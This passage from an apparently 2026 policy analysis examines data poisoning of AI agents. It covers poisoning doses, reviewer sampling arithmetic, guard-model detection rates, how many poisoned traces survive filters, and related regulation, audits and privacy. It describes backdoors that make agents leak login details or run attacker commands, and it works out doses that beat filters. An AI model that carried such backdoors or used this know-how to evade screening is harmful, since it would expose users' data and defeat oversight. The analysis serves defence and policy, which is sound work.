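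Staying with Chinese suppliers also has risks. The chairs note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. A company can keep running a model it has already downloaded but might not get the next version.

A complete ban would be difficult to enforce and might not survive in court. According to Outlook India, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that a ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech because the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of CNAS thought the administration might also worry about harming start-ups that depend on the models. Both thought procurement rules and published findings on security risks would be more workable. Large technology companies were resisting broad restrictions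 by July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) combines restrictions with testing and standards.

For a military system or a power grid, avoiding a supplier that a rival government could compel seems worth some loss of capability. The replacement still needs the same checks. For an online shop, the risk is much smaller, and limiting what the agent can do would probably reduce it more than switching to a model from another country.

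### Evidence that would change the answer

A working trigger in a Chinese model would greatly strengthen the case for exclusion, especially if other laboratories could reproduce the behaviour from the published file. It would not by itself prove that the maker was responsible, since poisoned public text could have had the same effect. Training records showing that employees added the poisoned examples, or a government order to add them, would be much stronger evidence.

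The case for exclusion would weaken if tests began to find backdoors reliably. The most useful evidence would come from blind trials, in which one team plants backdoors designed to evade the tests and another team looks for them without knowing which models are affected.

A confirmed case of a foreign government poisoning an American model would also weaken the argument from ownership, because it would narrow the difference in estimated risk between suppliers. In the earlier example, if the reviewer raised the chance of a backdoor in the second supplier's model from 0.5% to 2%, a test would need to detect only about 63% of backdoors, instead of 91%, to make up for the difference.

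## How much data a reviewer must read, and what can be missed

People who want to inspect the data and people who would rather look elsewhere disagree mainly about how many bad samples an attacker needs and how likely a reader is to notice one. If a few hundred can corrupt an agent and a reviewer can't find them with reasonable effort, the time is better spent on provenance, the base model or testing.

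### The 250-document result

The best-known estimate comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model normally got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text.

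The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which a poisoned model produced after the trigger. The team measured it by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The number needed stayed about the same even though the 250 documents' share of training tokens fell by a factor of more than 20, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

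Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor that made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the number of poisoned samples needed.

Gibberish is among the easiest behaviours to plant, though, and the team tested for it before the models had any further training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a harder test. The researchers poisoned the first stage of training, used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, and checked whether a trigger made them run an attacker's command. They gave each agent 32 tries per prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent ran the command even once.

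With 250 poisoned documents, none of the five agents tested ever ran the command. With 2,500, an agent with 4 billion parameters ran it on 1.4% of prompts. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents, the average rose to 92.7% for one type of trigger but 10.5% for another. The runs with fewer documents used one random seed each and are noisy. For example, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.8% in the one with 4 billion. So 250 documents is a good estimate for making a model produce gibberish, but probably far too low for planting a harmful action in an agent through its earliest training data.

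### Doses for agent traces

An attacker who can poison the fine-tuning traces needs much less. Boisvert and colleagues varied the amount of directly poisoned data in both settings. A τ-bench sample is a whole customer-service conversation, while a WebArena sample is a single step with one observation and one action.

| Dataset | Poisoned samples | Share of data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
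| τ-bench, about 4,000 samples | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena, about 45,000 samples | 225 | 0.5% | The smallest dose with any effect |
| | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On τ-bench, the backdoor almost never worked with 80 poisoned samples but almost always worked with 100. If the threshold is that sharp, a filter that removed 20 of 100 poisoned samples would have stopped the attack, while removing 100 of 200 would have had almost no effect.

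The threshold also depends on the model and the trigger. With 200 poisoned samples, the attack worked 47% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and more than 99% of the time on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the web setting, changing only the trigger cut attack success from 98.2% to 8.4% with the same amount of poisoned data. A reviewer therefore can't treat 100 or 225 as a safe limit for another agent.

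### Count or share

These doses don't show whether the poison's effect depends on the number of poisoned traces or on their share of the dataset. Each dataset had a fixed size, so the two rose together. If the share matters, a developer can dilute the poison by adding clean traces, but if the number matters, adding them only makes the poison harder to find.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter tool-using agent 161 times, separately varying the number of poisoned conversations (25 to 3,181) and clean ones (795 to 3,181). The backdoor made the agent steal the user's login details, and they counted it as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time.

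No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that level, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned conversations predicted success better than their share of the data did. When the share was 25 to 35%, 22 of 48 runs succeeded, but only 6 of 17 did at 35 to 45%. Chance also mattered a lot near the threshold. Four runs on the same mixture, with different random seeds, had almost identical training error but attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

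Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a bigger clean dataset doesn't protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their evidence is limited because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. With at most 3,181 clean conversations, 750 poisoned ones made up at least 19% of the total. The experiment can't show what 1,000 poisoned conversations would do among 100,000 clean ones, which is closer to what a developer with a large collection would face.

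Poisoning too much of the data can expose a backdoor, which limits the attacker. In these experiments, when poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 working backdoors also went off on more than 2% of ordinary requests, where a tester could notice them. When poisoned conversations were not the majority, only 5 of 36 working backdoors did.

The main opposing result comes from Draganov and colleagues, who trained a model to be fond of Catholicism using answers that did not mention it. The strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned samples in the training data rather than their number. At a 40% share, a mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

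The two results may both be right, because the planted behaviours are different. Clean data doesn't affect a backdoor's response to its trigger. A general preference has no trigger, so every clean answer to a similar question moves the model back towards normal, and more clean answers move it further. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, dilution would help against diffuse changes in an agent's character but not much against backdoors.

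Other studies suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed varies between backdoors. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, for a backdoor that makes chatbots agree to harmful requests. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned samples gave a success rate of at least 99% in some scenarios. In others, the rate stayed below 8% even with twice the proportion of poisoned data, perhaps because the poisoned examples were less varied. Hughes and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted a backdoor that changed its safety labels but was the most susceptible of their models to one that removed its refusals.

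When planning a review, it seems safer to assume that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the dataset. A reviewer who wrongly expects clean data to dilute the poison could approve a dataset containing several hundred working poisoned examples. The opposite mistake only leads to some unnecessary reading.

### The chance of drawing a poisoned sample

Random reading follows the same arithmetic as random testing for a trigger. If a share $p$ of a dataset is poisoned and a reviewer reads $n$ samples chosen at random, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned sample is

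$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Setting $P$ to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works well when $p$ is small. The formula gives very different amounts of reading for traces and for pretraining text.

| Dataset | Poisoned share | Samples to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, 100 in 4,000 | 2.5% | About 120 |
| WebArena, 454 in 45,000 | 1% | About 300 |
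| WebArena, 225 in 45,000 | 0.5% | About 600 |
| Training text of the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents | 0.00016% | About 1.9 million |

The last figure is correct only if the poisoned documents are of average length, because it uses a share of tokens as the share of documents. If the clean documents were half as long, there would be twice as many, and the reviewer would have to read about 3.7 million.

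None of these studies measured how fast people read traces, so the times here rest on assumed speeds. If judging one web step takes two minutes, a sample of 600 would take 20 hours, and all 45,000 would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person. At $50 an hour, the sample costs $1,000 and the full reading $75,000. A τ-bench conversation is longer than a web step. At ten minutes each, the 120 conversations would take 20 hours, and all 4,000 would take about 670.

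If the 1.9 million documents are as long on average as the poisoned ones, a fast reader might need five minutes for each, or about 158,000 hours in total. That is roughly 80 years of full-time work, so nobody can inspect all the data in this kind of dataset. But in a set of agent traces, a reviewer can expect to open a poisoned sample within a few days.

### Having it on the screen is not enough

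The reader also has to recognise it. If $r$ is the chance that a reader recognises a poisoned sample, the formula becomes

$$P = 1 - (1-pr)^n, \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{pr}.$$

If 225 of 45,000 samples are poisoned, a reader who recognises half of the poisoned samples they see needs to read about 1,200 samples, taking about 40 hours, to be likely to find one. A reader who recognises a tenth needs to read about 6,000, taking about 200 hours. At a recognition rate of 0.1%, roughly that of the worst guard model on directly poisoned web data, a reader would probably find nothing even after reading the entire dataset.

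The formula still overstates how much a reviewer will catch, because it assumes that misses are independent. A reviewer who doesn't know that a certain tool call is suspicious will probably miss it every time. Reading ten times as many samples wouldn't help, but a second reviewer with different experience might.

Recognizing a poisoned trace is harder than coming across one, and how hard it is depends on what the attacker planted. A person who checks where each tool call sends its data will probably spot a customer's address going to an unknown server. The same person would find little in the harmless-looking traces that passed on a tendency to delete. Draganov and colleagues report that their poisoned samples looked benign even to them, although they knew what was in the data.

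If a reader goes through 600 random samples and finds nothing, probably less than 0.5% of the dataset is poisoned with things that this reader would recognise. The result gives no information about poisoned samples that the reader would not recognise.

### What the flags cost

Most developers would have software read everything and show people only what it flags. Take the web dataset with 454 poisoned samples among 45,000, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which had the highest detection rate on directly poisoned web data. It caught 7.46% of the poison and wrongly flagged 9.32% of the clean samples:

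$$454 \times 0.0746 \approx 34, \qquad 44{,}546 \times 0.0932 \approx 4{,}200.$$

A reviewer would have to read more than 4,000 flagged samples to find 34 poisoned ones, a rate of 0.8%. The dataset as a whole is 1% poisoned, so picking samples at random would work slightly better.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to all four guard models that Boisvert and colleagues tested. It assumes two minutes per sample and a reader who recognises every poisoned sample.

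| Method | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples read | Hours | Poisoned samples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 600 | 6 | 594 | 20 | 448 |
| Granite Guardian | 0 or 1 | 27 | 1 | About 453 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 or 5 | 356 | 12 | About 450 |
| AprielGuard | 14 | 276 | 10 | 440 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 34 | 4,200 | 140 | 420 |
| Reading everything | 454 | 44,546 | 1,500 | 0 |

None of the guard models removes enough poison to matter. But AprielGuard could be useful to a reviewer who only wants to know whether the data contains an attack. It finds 14 examples in 10 hours, while the random sample takes 20 hours to find 6. A few examples may then be enough to trace most of the others, as in an audit of tampered pages. For this purpose, a low detection rate is less of a problem than frequent false alarms.

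Human readers raise false alarms too. If 600 samples contain three poisoned ones and the reader wrongly suspects 2% of the rest, the reader will have about 12 false leads to investigate. That is manageable, but the same false-alarm rate across the full dataset would produce about 900.

### What survives a filter

If an attacker plants $m$ samples and a filter catches a share $d$ of them, $m(1-d)$ get through. An attacker who needs $k$ samples in the final dataset therefore has to plant

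$$m = \frac{k}{1-d}.$$

A filter would have to catch about 82% of the 1,242 environment-poisoned web samples to leave fewer than 225, but the best guard model caught 69.3%. On τ-bench, a filter would have to catch 60% of the 200 poisoned samples to leave 80, the dose that had almost no effect, but the best detection rate was 20.8%, which would leave 158. Boisvert and colleagues infer that enough poison would survive filtering to compromise the model. They base this on the doses in their other experiments, which used a different attack, and don't report training a model on the filtered data.

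A filter that removes a lot of clean data can raise the poisoned share. Suppose 100 of 4,000 τ-bench samples are poisoned, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard screens them, catching 7.8% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagging 51.8% of the clean ones. About 92 poisoned samples and 1,880 clean ones remain, so the poisoned share rises from 2.5% to 4.7%. The filter helps a little if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, but makes things worse if it depends on their share.

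Banerjee and Aarne use the same formula in the calculation described earlier. For a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training text, about 287 million poisoned tokens would be enough to beat a 99.9% filter, and 29 million would be enough to beat a 99% filter.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **250 documents are enough.** The imagined model is almost 400 times as large as the largest one that Souly and colleagues trained, and the figure applies to gibberish before any further training.
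- **Each document has 1,150 tokens.** Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680, which would raise the 287 million to 420 million. This changes little.
- **The filter raises no false alarms.** Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A false-alarm rate of just 1% would discard a trillion tokens of good text.
- **The attacker can get a thousand times as much poison into the data without anyone noticing.** That means 250,000 documents in place of 250, which might be easier to spot as a group.

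The first assumption, about whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text, matters most. Suppose the attacker wants an agent that runs commands, and needs the roughly 500,000 documents (about 100 million tokens) that produced the 92.7% result. If the number matters, the attacker would have to plant 100 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the imagined training text, to get enough past a filter that catches 99.9% of them. That would be a huge operation, though perhaps possible for a government, so the filter would be a serious obstacle. If the attacker instead needs the surviving poisoned text to equal 0.1% of the training text, they would have to plant 100 trillion tokens, as much as the whole training set, and the filter would be practically a complete defence.

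### Experiments that would settle it

Testing whether the count or the share of poisoned traces determines an attack's success would require an experiment on agent traces with a much wider range of clean dataset sizes. A team could plant 100, 300 or 1,000 poisoned traces among 4,000, 40,000 or 400,000 clean ones and train five models on each mixture, for a total of 45 runs. One hundred poisoned traces should work about as well among 400,000 clean traces as among 4,000 if the count determines success, while 100 among 4,000 should match 1,000 among 40,000 if the share does. Running the experiment once with a triggered leak and once with a general preference would also test whether the type of behaviour explains the conflicting results. Several seeds per mixture are essential because chance had such a large effect on the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues.

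A blind trial with human reviewers is still needed to measure recognition. Some reviewers would get clean datasets and others poisoned ones, without knowing which, and the organisers would measure detection, false alarms and minutes per trace. Reviewers should also do the task with and without seeing the user's original goal, because the guard models seem to have lacked context.

The poison has to be as rare as it would be in reality, because people who expect to find something will look harder. The trial therefore needs many reviewers. If 0.5% of samples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 600 will see about three poisoned ones. Fifty reviewers would make 150 judgments on poisoned samples, enough to estimate the recognition rate to within about eight percentage points. With another fifty reviewers reading clean data, the trial would take 2,000 hours and cost around $100,000 at the rate assumed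 above. That is a small sum for a large AI company, and the trial would replace the least reliable number in these calculations with a measured one.

A third experiment would train agents on the samples that a filter or human reviewer let through. These samples may be the subtlest and teach the behaviour less well, in which case the survival figures overstate the danger. An attacker may also have refined them against that filter, so the attacking team should get several attempts and see which of its samples were caught.

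## Whether review should be required, and who may see the data

AI companies don't have to run trials with human reviewers, and a bad result would be awkward to explain to customers. Some people therefore want security reviews to be required by law. Others think the methods are too immature for that and would rely on guidance and contracts instead. Any review, required or not, also raises the question of who may see the data, which can contain trade secrets and personal information.

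### Guidance and contracts

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market forces will lead to investment in better defences, but none of their four recommendations to the US government would initially impose a legal duty on companies.

One proposal begins with staged attacks on AI companies that agree to take part. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into data stores and computing clusters. Private security firms would try to poison models, using separate test systems to avoid ruining a real training run. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for leading developers with large federal contracts.

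They also want NIST to write voluntary security standards with three levels of protection. The lowest level would defend against attackers with up to $1 million and about ten experienced people, and the highest against governments that can spend close to $1 billion. A hostile contractor can submit 100 bad traces with far fewer resources than either of these attackers has.

The other two proposals are for a centre where companies and security agencies share information about attacks, and for three government research programmes. Antitrust law may make companies hesitate to tell competitors about poisoned data, so Banerjee and Aarne want explicit legal protection for doing so. The centre might reveal more poisoned data than the standards would, because a company that found a bad website could warn everyone else who had collected traces there.

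Friedman and Leiserson would start with requirements set by buyers. Their template contract clause requires a supplier to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets and tools in its AI system, complete enough to assess quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects the system. The payment card industry already requires a similar inventory for software. The supplier wouldn't have to hand over the inventory, so buyers could use the clause now, before anyone agrees on a standard AI bill of materials.

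They worry that a legal requirement without an agreed format would force vendors to present similar data differently to each customer and give the industry a reason to oppose the whole idea. But they do want a requirement eventually. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to decide what a bill of materials should contain and another 180 to write it into federal contracts, almost two years in total.

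Supporters of legal duties think this leaves too much to the companies. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A buyer usually can't tell a clean dataset from a poisoned one, so a careful vendor has trouble charging more for its care. If an agent leaks a shopper's address, the shopper bears much of the harm but had no say in the contract for the training data. Small buyers also have little power to make a large model maker disclose anything.

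The best reply is that a law can only require checks that exist. A developer could satisfy a duty to screen traces by running a guard model that catches 0.1% of the poison. This objection is much weaker against a duty to keep records, save the pages that agents read, or report attacks, since developers already know how to do all three.

### Disclosure rules in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* gives the format. Providers must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025). One of the firm's lawyers argues that nobody may use the template to demand overly detailed information.

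The summary describes sources, so it would not reveal poisoned data. It might name the kettle shop if the shop were a large enough source, but the entry would look the same whether or not the shop's pages contained hidden instructions. The summary's main purpose is to help people exercise their rights over copyright and personal data, as *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), a study from Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, explains. The Commission won't audit the underlying content either, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent experts, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

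The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that later that month the office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries. It also sent model providers requests for information about security and independent evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. An evaluation could expose a backdoor that is easy to trigger, but the office would have as much difficulty as any other tester in finding one with a secret trigger.

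California's AB 2013 also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). These summaries have the same limitation as the EU's. The state's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An incident report could lead investigators to poisoned data, but only after something had gone wrong.

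Two newer California laws set up a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that verify AI systems. They may produce better auditors, but neither by itself reveals what is in a dataset. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go further by requiring independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Verifiers present during training could examine the data itself, if the final rules let them.

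### The bills before Congress

Federal policy is still mostly voluntary. President Trump's June executive order invites developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. A White House group called the SI Force has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

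Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth, the American AI Security Act, would send models to the National Security Agency (NSA) first, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. None had become law by early December.

| Bill | Who would examine the model | Effect on release | Would it reveal poisoned data? |
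|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards | Possibly, if evaluators may open the training data |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Only if a test happened to set off the backdoor, or verifiers could see the data |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | As for MONITOR |
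| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Unlikely, because reviews look for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities |

No bill described in these accounts requires anyone to search training data for poison. The American AI Security Act comes closest to giving reviewers the material they would need, because developers would have to supply information about a model's training. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could get another 30. At two minutes per step, about nine people could read all 45,000 steps of the web dataset in the first 30 days, but not the trillions of words used to train a leading model. If the government missed its deadline, the bill would let the developer release the model.

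The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this timing the Act's biggest problem.

A June draft of a federal bill would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models, including California's disclosure law, AB 2013. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

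### The burden on small developers

Most proposals try to spare small companies. Banerjee and Aarne would apply their measures only to the most advanced models, to avoid unnecessary costs for research that poses little risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The web agents in the poisoning experiments took at most 20 hours to train on eight graphics processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is less than $500, or about 1/200,000 of the bill's threshold.

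But the experiments show that such small, cheap agents are easy to poison. An agent that handles payments can harm its users even if it cost little to train. A rule that covered only leading developers would therefore exempt many of the companies to which the evidence most directly applies.

The EU takes the opposite approach and requires a summary from every provider of a general-purpose model, though a company that only makes a narrow shopping agent may fall outside the rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 million in annual revenue could be fined up to 75% of it. A regulator would probably fine a small company much less, but the possibility of the maximum could still deter a start-up.

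Putting the main duty on whoever sells the traces or publishes the base model may be cheaper. Reading all 45,000 web steps would cost about $75,000 at the rates assumed earlier. A vendor with 50 customers could pay this once and add $1,500 to each customer's price, but a vendor with only two customers would find the cost much harder to pass on. Customers would still have to check their own additions.

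### Who pays when a supplier's data is corrupt

Suppose the agent sends a shopper's address to a stranger, and the developer traces the behaviour to data it bought. The shopper would probably turn first to the company that runs the agent. That company would turn to the developer, and the developer to the data vendor. The person who tampered with the shop's page is the most to blame but may be impossible to find.

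Friedman and Leiserson note that if a product differs from its bill of materials, the difference can itself be a breach of contract. A government supplier that makes a false statement about its records could also face a claim under existing law. But a vendor can accurately list a poisoned dataset, so the buyer needs other promises too. The vendor might agree to save the pages the teacher model used, run agreed checks, report any breach within a few days, and pay for retraining if the data turns out to be corrupt.

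Even a good contract may not cover the whole loss. Suppliers often limit their liability to the fees they received. If a developer paid $50,000 for traces and the leak cost it $2 million, it would still bear $1.95 million under such a limit. A higher limit or insurance would help, but an insurer would want to know how likely poisoning is, and nobody has good figures.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An injured person could then sue the developer without having to find the bad trace. Developers would also have a stronger reason to check their suppliers, since they might not recover what they pay in damages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm would give other obligations consequences, but that somebody still has to turn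 the principle into a workable standard.

That standard is hard to apply to poisoned data because someone must decide what counts as reasonable care. Blaming a developer for missing a trace of poisoning that no known check can find would be harsh. But it seems fair to hold the developer responsible for giving an agent unrestricted access to customer data, because the developer could have limited the damage without finding the backdoor.

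### An audit trial to compare voluntary and required review

A trial could measure whether requiring review improves detection. An organiser would recruit 80 data suppliers and randomly assign half to compulsory outside audits, while the rest followed voluntary guidance and their contracts. The organiser would then plant harmless traces in test copies of some datasets and leave others clean. Suppliers would not know which datasets contained traces, and nobody would train a product on the test copies.

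With 40 suppliers in each group and one poisoned dataset per supplier, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true detection rates were 30% and 60%. It should also record false alarms, cost and how much clean data each supplier threw away. The case for requiring audits would be weak if compulsory audits found little more than voluntary ones, but relying on guidance alone would be hard to defend if they found twice as much at a bearable cost.

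### Publishing sources and filters

People who favour openness point out that outsiders find problems that companies miss. Boisvert and colleagues had access to four guard models, so they could run them on agent traces and show how badly the models performed. If the developers had kept those models secret, customers might still assume they worked. A public list of sources also helps after an attack. If someone discovers that a shop's pages were tampered with, outsiders can see which developers used the shop as a source and ask them about it.

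The argument for keeping data sources confidential is that attackers could also read a published list of them. Suppose an attacker can tamper with any 10 of 20,000 shopping sites, and a developer collects traces from 200 of them. An attacker who picks sites at random will hit an average of 0.1 sites that the developer uses, but one who has the list can hit 10. The list helps the attacker only if the developer returns to the same sites for its next dataset. A summary that names only the largest sources reveals less, because an attacker could probably guess many of them.

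Publishing a filter would also help attackers, so Banerjee and Aarne want filters kept secret. Secrecy protects less, though, when the filter is a public guard model. For a similar reason, they want the detailed results of their staged attacks classified and anonymised lessons shared with the participating companies. But in their fictional scenario, Chinese operatives learn how a company's filters work by breaking into its systems, so a developer shouldn't depend on secrecy alone.

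Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their datasets confidential, because the data may show which tasks they are working on and how they get good results. A buyer can sometimes get what it needs without that information. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to avoid data collected without privacy protections. It could ask for a certificate or an outside assessment instead of a full list of sources.

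A developer could similarly publish a filter's detection and false-alarm rates on a hidden test set while keeping its rules secret. This would show buyers how well the filter worked without telling attackers much about how to get past it.

### Summaries, auditors and government evaluators

A public summary is the easiest form of access to provide and reaches the most people, but readers can't use it to find a bad trace. A confidential auditor can open the traces and saved pages, plant test samples and question the people who collected the data. How much the audit achieves depends on its terms.

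In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised researchers "employee level" access. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said the assessors had very narrow access, only two really seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the law require independent evaluators with "employee-like access".

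For a data review, access to employees could matter as much as access to files. An engineer may remember that a crawler ran without its usual filter one weekend, even if nobody logged it. But Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that access alone doesn't produce useful results. An auditor who is allowed into the building but can't choose which traces to open will learn little about the data.

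Auditors also need independence, because an auditor who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason not to report problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely too much on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

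Government evaluators don't have that problem, and some can see classified information about attackers. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading laboratories, provided the agency has enough staff. Government assessment wouldn't work for the thousands of companies that fine-tune agents. If a government team copied the data, thieves would also have another target, and foreign customers might object to the government having access.

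Confidential review by auditors whom the developer doesn't choose seems the most practical option for most agent datasets, with government evaluators reviewing the few systems where an attack would threaten national security. Public summaries would still help identify affected companies after someone finds a bad source.

Two measurements would test this judgment. In one, confidential auditors and government evaluators would examine copies of the same datasets, some with planted traces, and the organiser would compare their detection rates, false alarms and hours spent. In the other, teams of attackers would try to get poisoned samples into a test pipeline, and only some teams would have the pipeline's source list and filter rules. If 30 of 100 samples got through without this information and 35 with it, secrecy would add little protection. If 90 got through with it, there would be a strong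 case for keeping the details confidential.

### Records about the people in the traces

A reviewer who finds a bad trace wants to know who recorded it, what else that person submitted and whether they used other accounts, which requires keeping records about workers. The traces may also show customers' addresses, colleagues' messages and anything else that was on the screen. Both can harm people if they leak. The Mercor hackers, for example, claimed to have taken contractors' identity documents.

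Data protection law in the EU and UK allows such records, but a company needs a lawful basis for them. Preventing poisoning could qualify as a "legitimate interest". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives network and information security as an example of such an interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The company has to weigh its interest against the effect on the people concerned, tell them what it records, collect no more than it needs and delete the data when it is no longer needed. People can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Consent is a weak basis for recording employees, because they may not feel free to refuse.

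The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has found developers falling short of these rules. Many don't sufficiently understand whether their training data contains personal information, and their assessments of legitimate interests often include too little about the impact on individuals, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* reports that ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have improved their practices or agreed to do so. The ICO also invited evidence on AI agents until 20 November to inform future guidance.

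Privacy oversight does not have to cause long delays. Ireland's Data Protection Commission made recommendations on 59% of the AI launches it dealt with in 2024 and 2025, but 95% of launches went ahead without being delayed by its involvement, according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026).

Security and privacy work sometimes requires the same records. Developers told the ICO's programme that they have trouble answering requests about personal data they can't easily find in large datasets. An index of contributors helps a developer remove an attacker's work and also lets the developer find and delete a person's recordings when that person asks.

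For routine reviews, a vendor could give each contributor a code and keep the names in a separate system. The buyer would see that contributor 417 recorded a suspicious trace and could ask for everything else under that code. The vendor would look up the name only if it had good reason to investigate. The codes remain personal data for the vendor because it can link them to names. However, a thief who stole only the traces would learn less.

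Reviewers can also replace customers' details with consistent placeholders. If "Address A" replaces a shopper's address both where the shopper types it and where the agent sends it, a reviewer can trace the address without knowing where the shopper lives. The replacement software must leave the destination of each tool call intact, or it might erase the evidence of a leak.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with tamper-proof records, because the developer can't keep a trace in write-once storage forever if its contributor has the right to have it erased. One solution is to store only hashes in the permanent log and to add a long random number to each file before hashing it. Deleting the file and the random number leaves a hash that nobody can practically link to the person, and the rest of the hash tree still works. Regulators may not all accept this as erasure, and deleting the trace doesn't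 remove what a model has already learned from it.

The remaining dispute is whether codes are enough or security requires verified identities. Suppose an attacker submits 200 poisoned traces through eight accounts, 25 from each. If a reviewer catches one account and the vendor can't link it to the others, 175 traces remain, more than the 100 that were enough in the customer-service experiment. Checking identities or payment details might expose all eight accounts.

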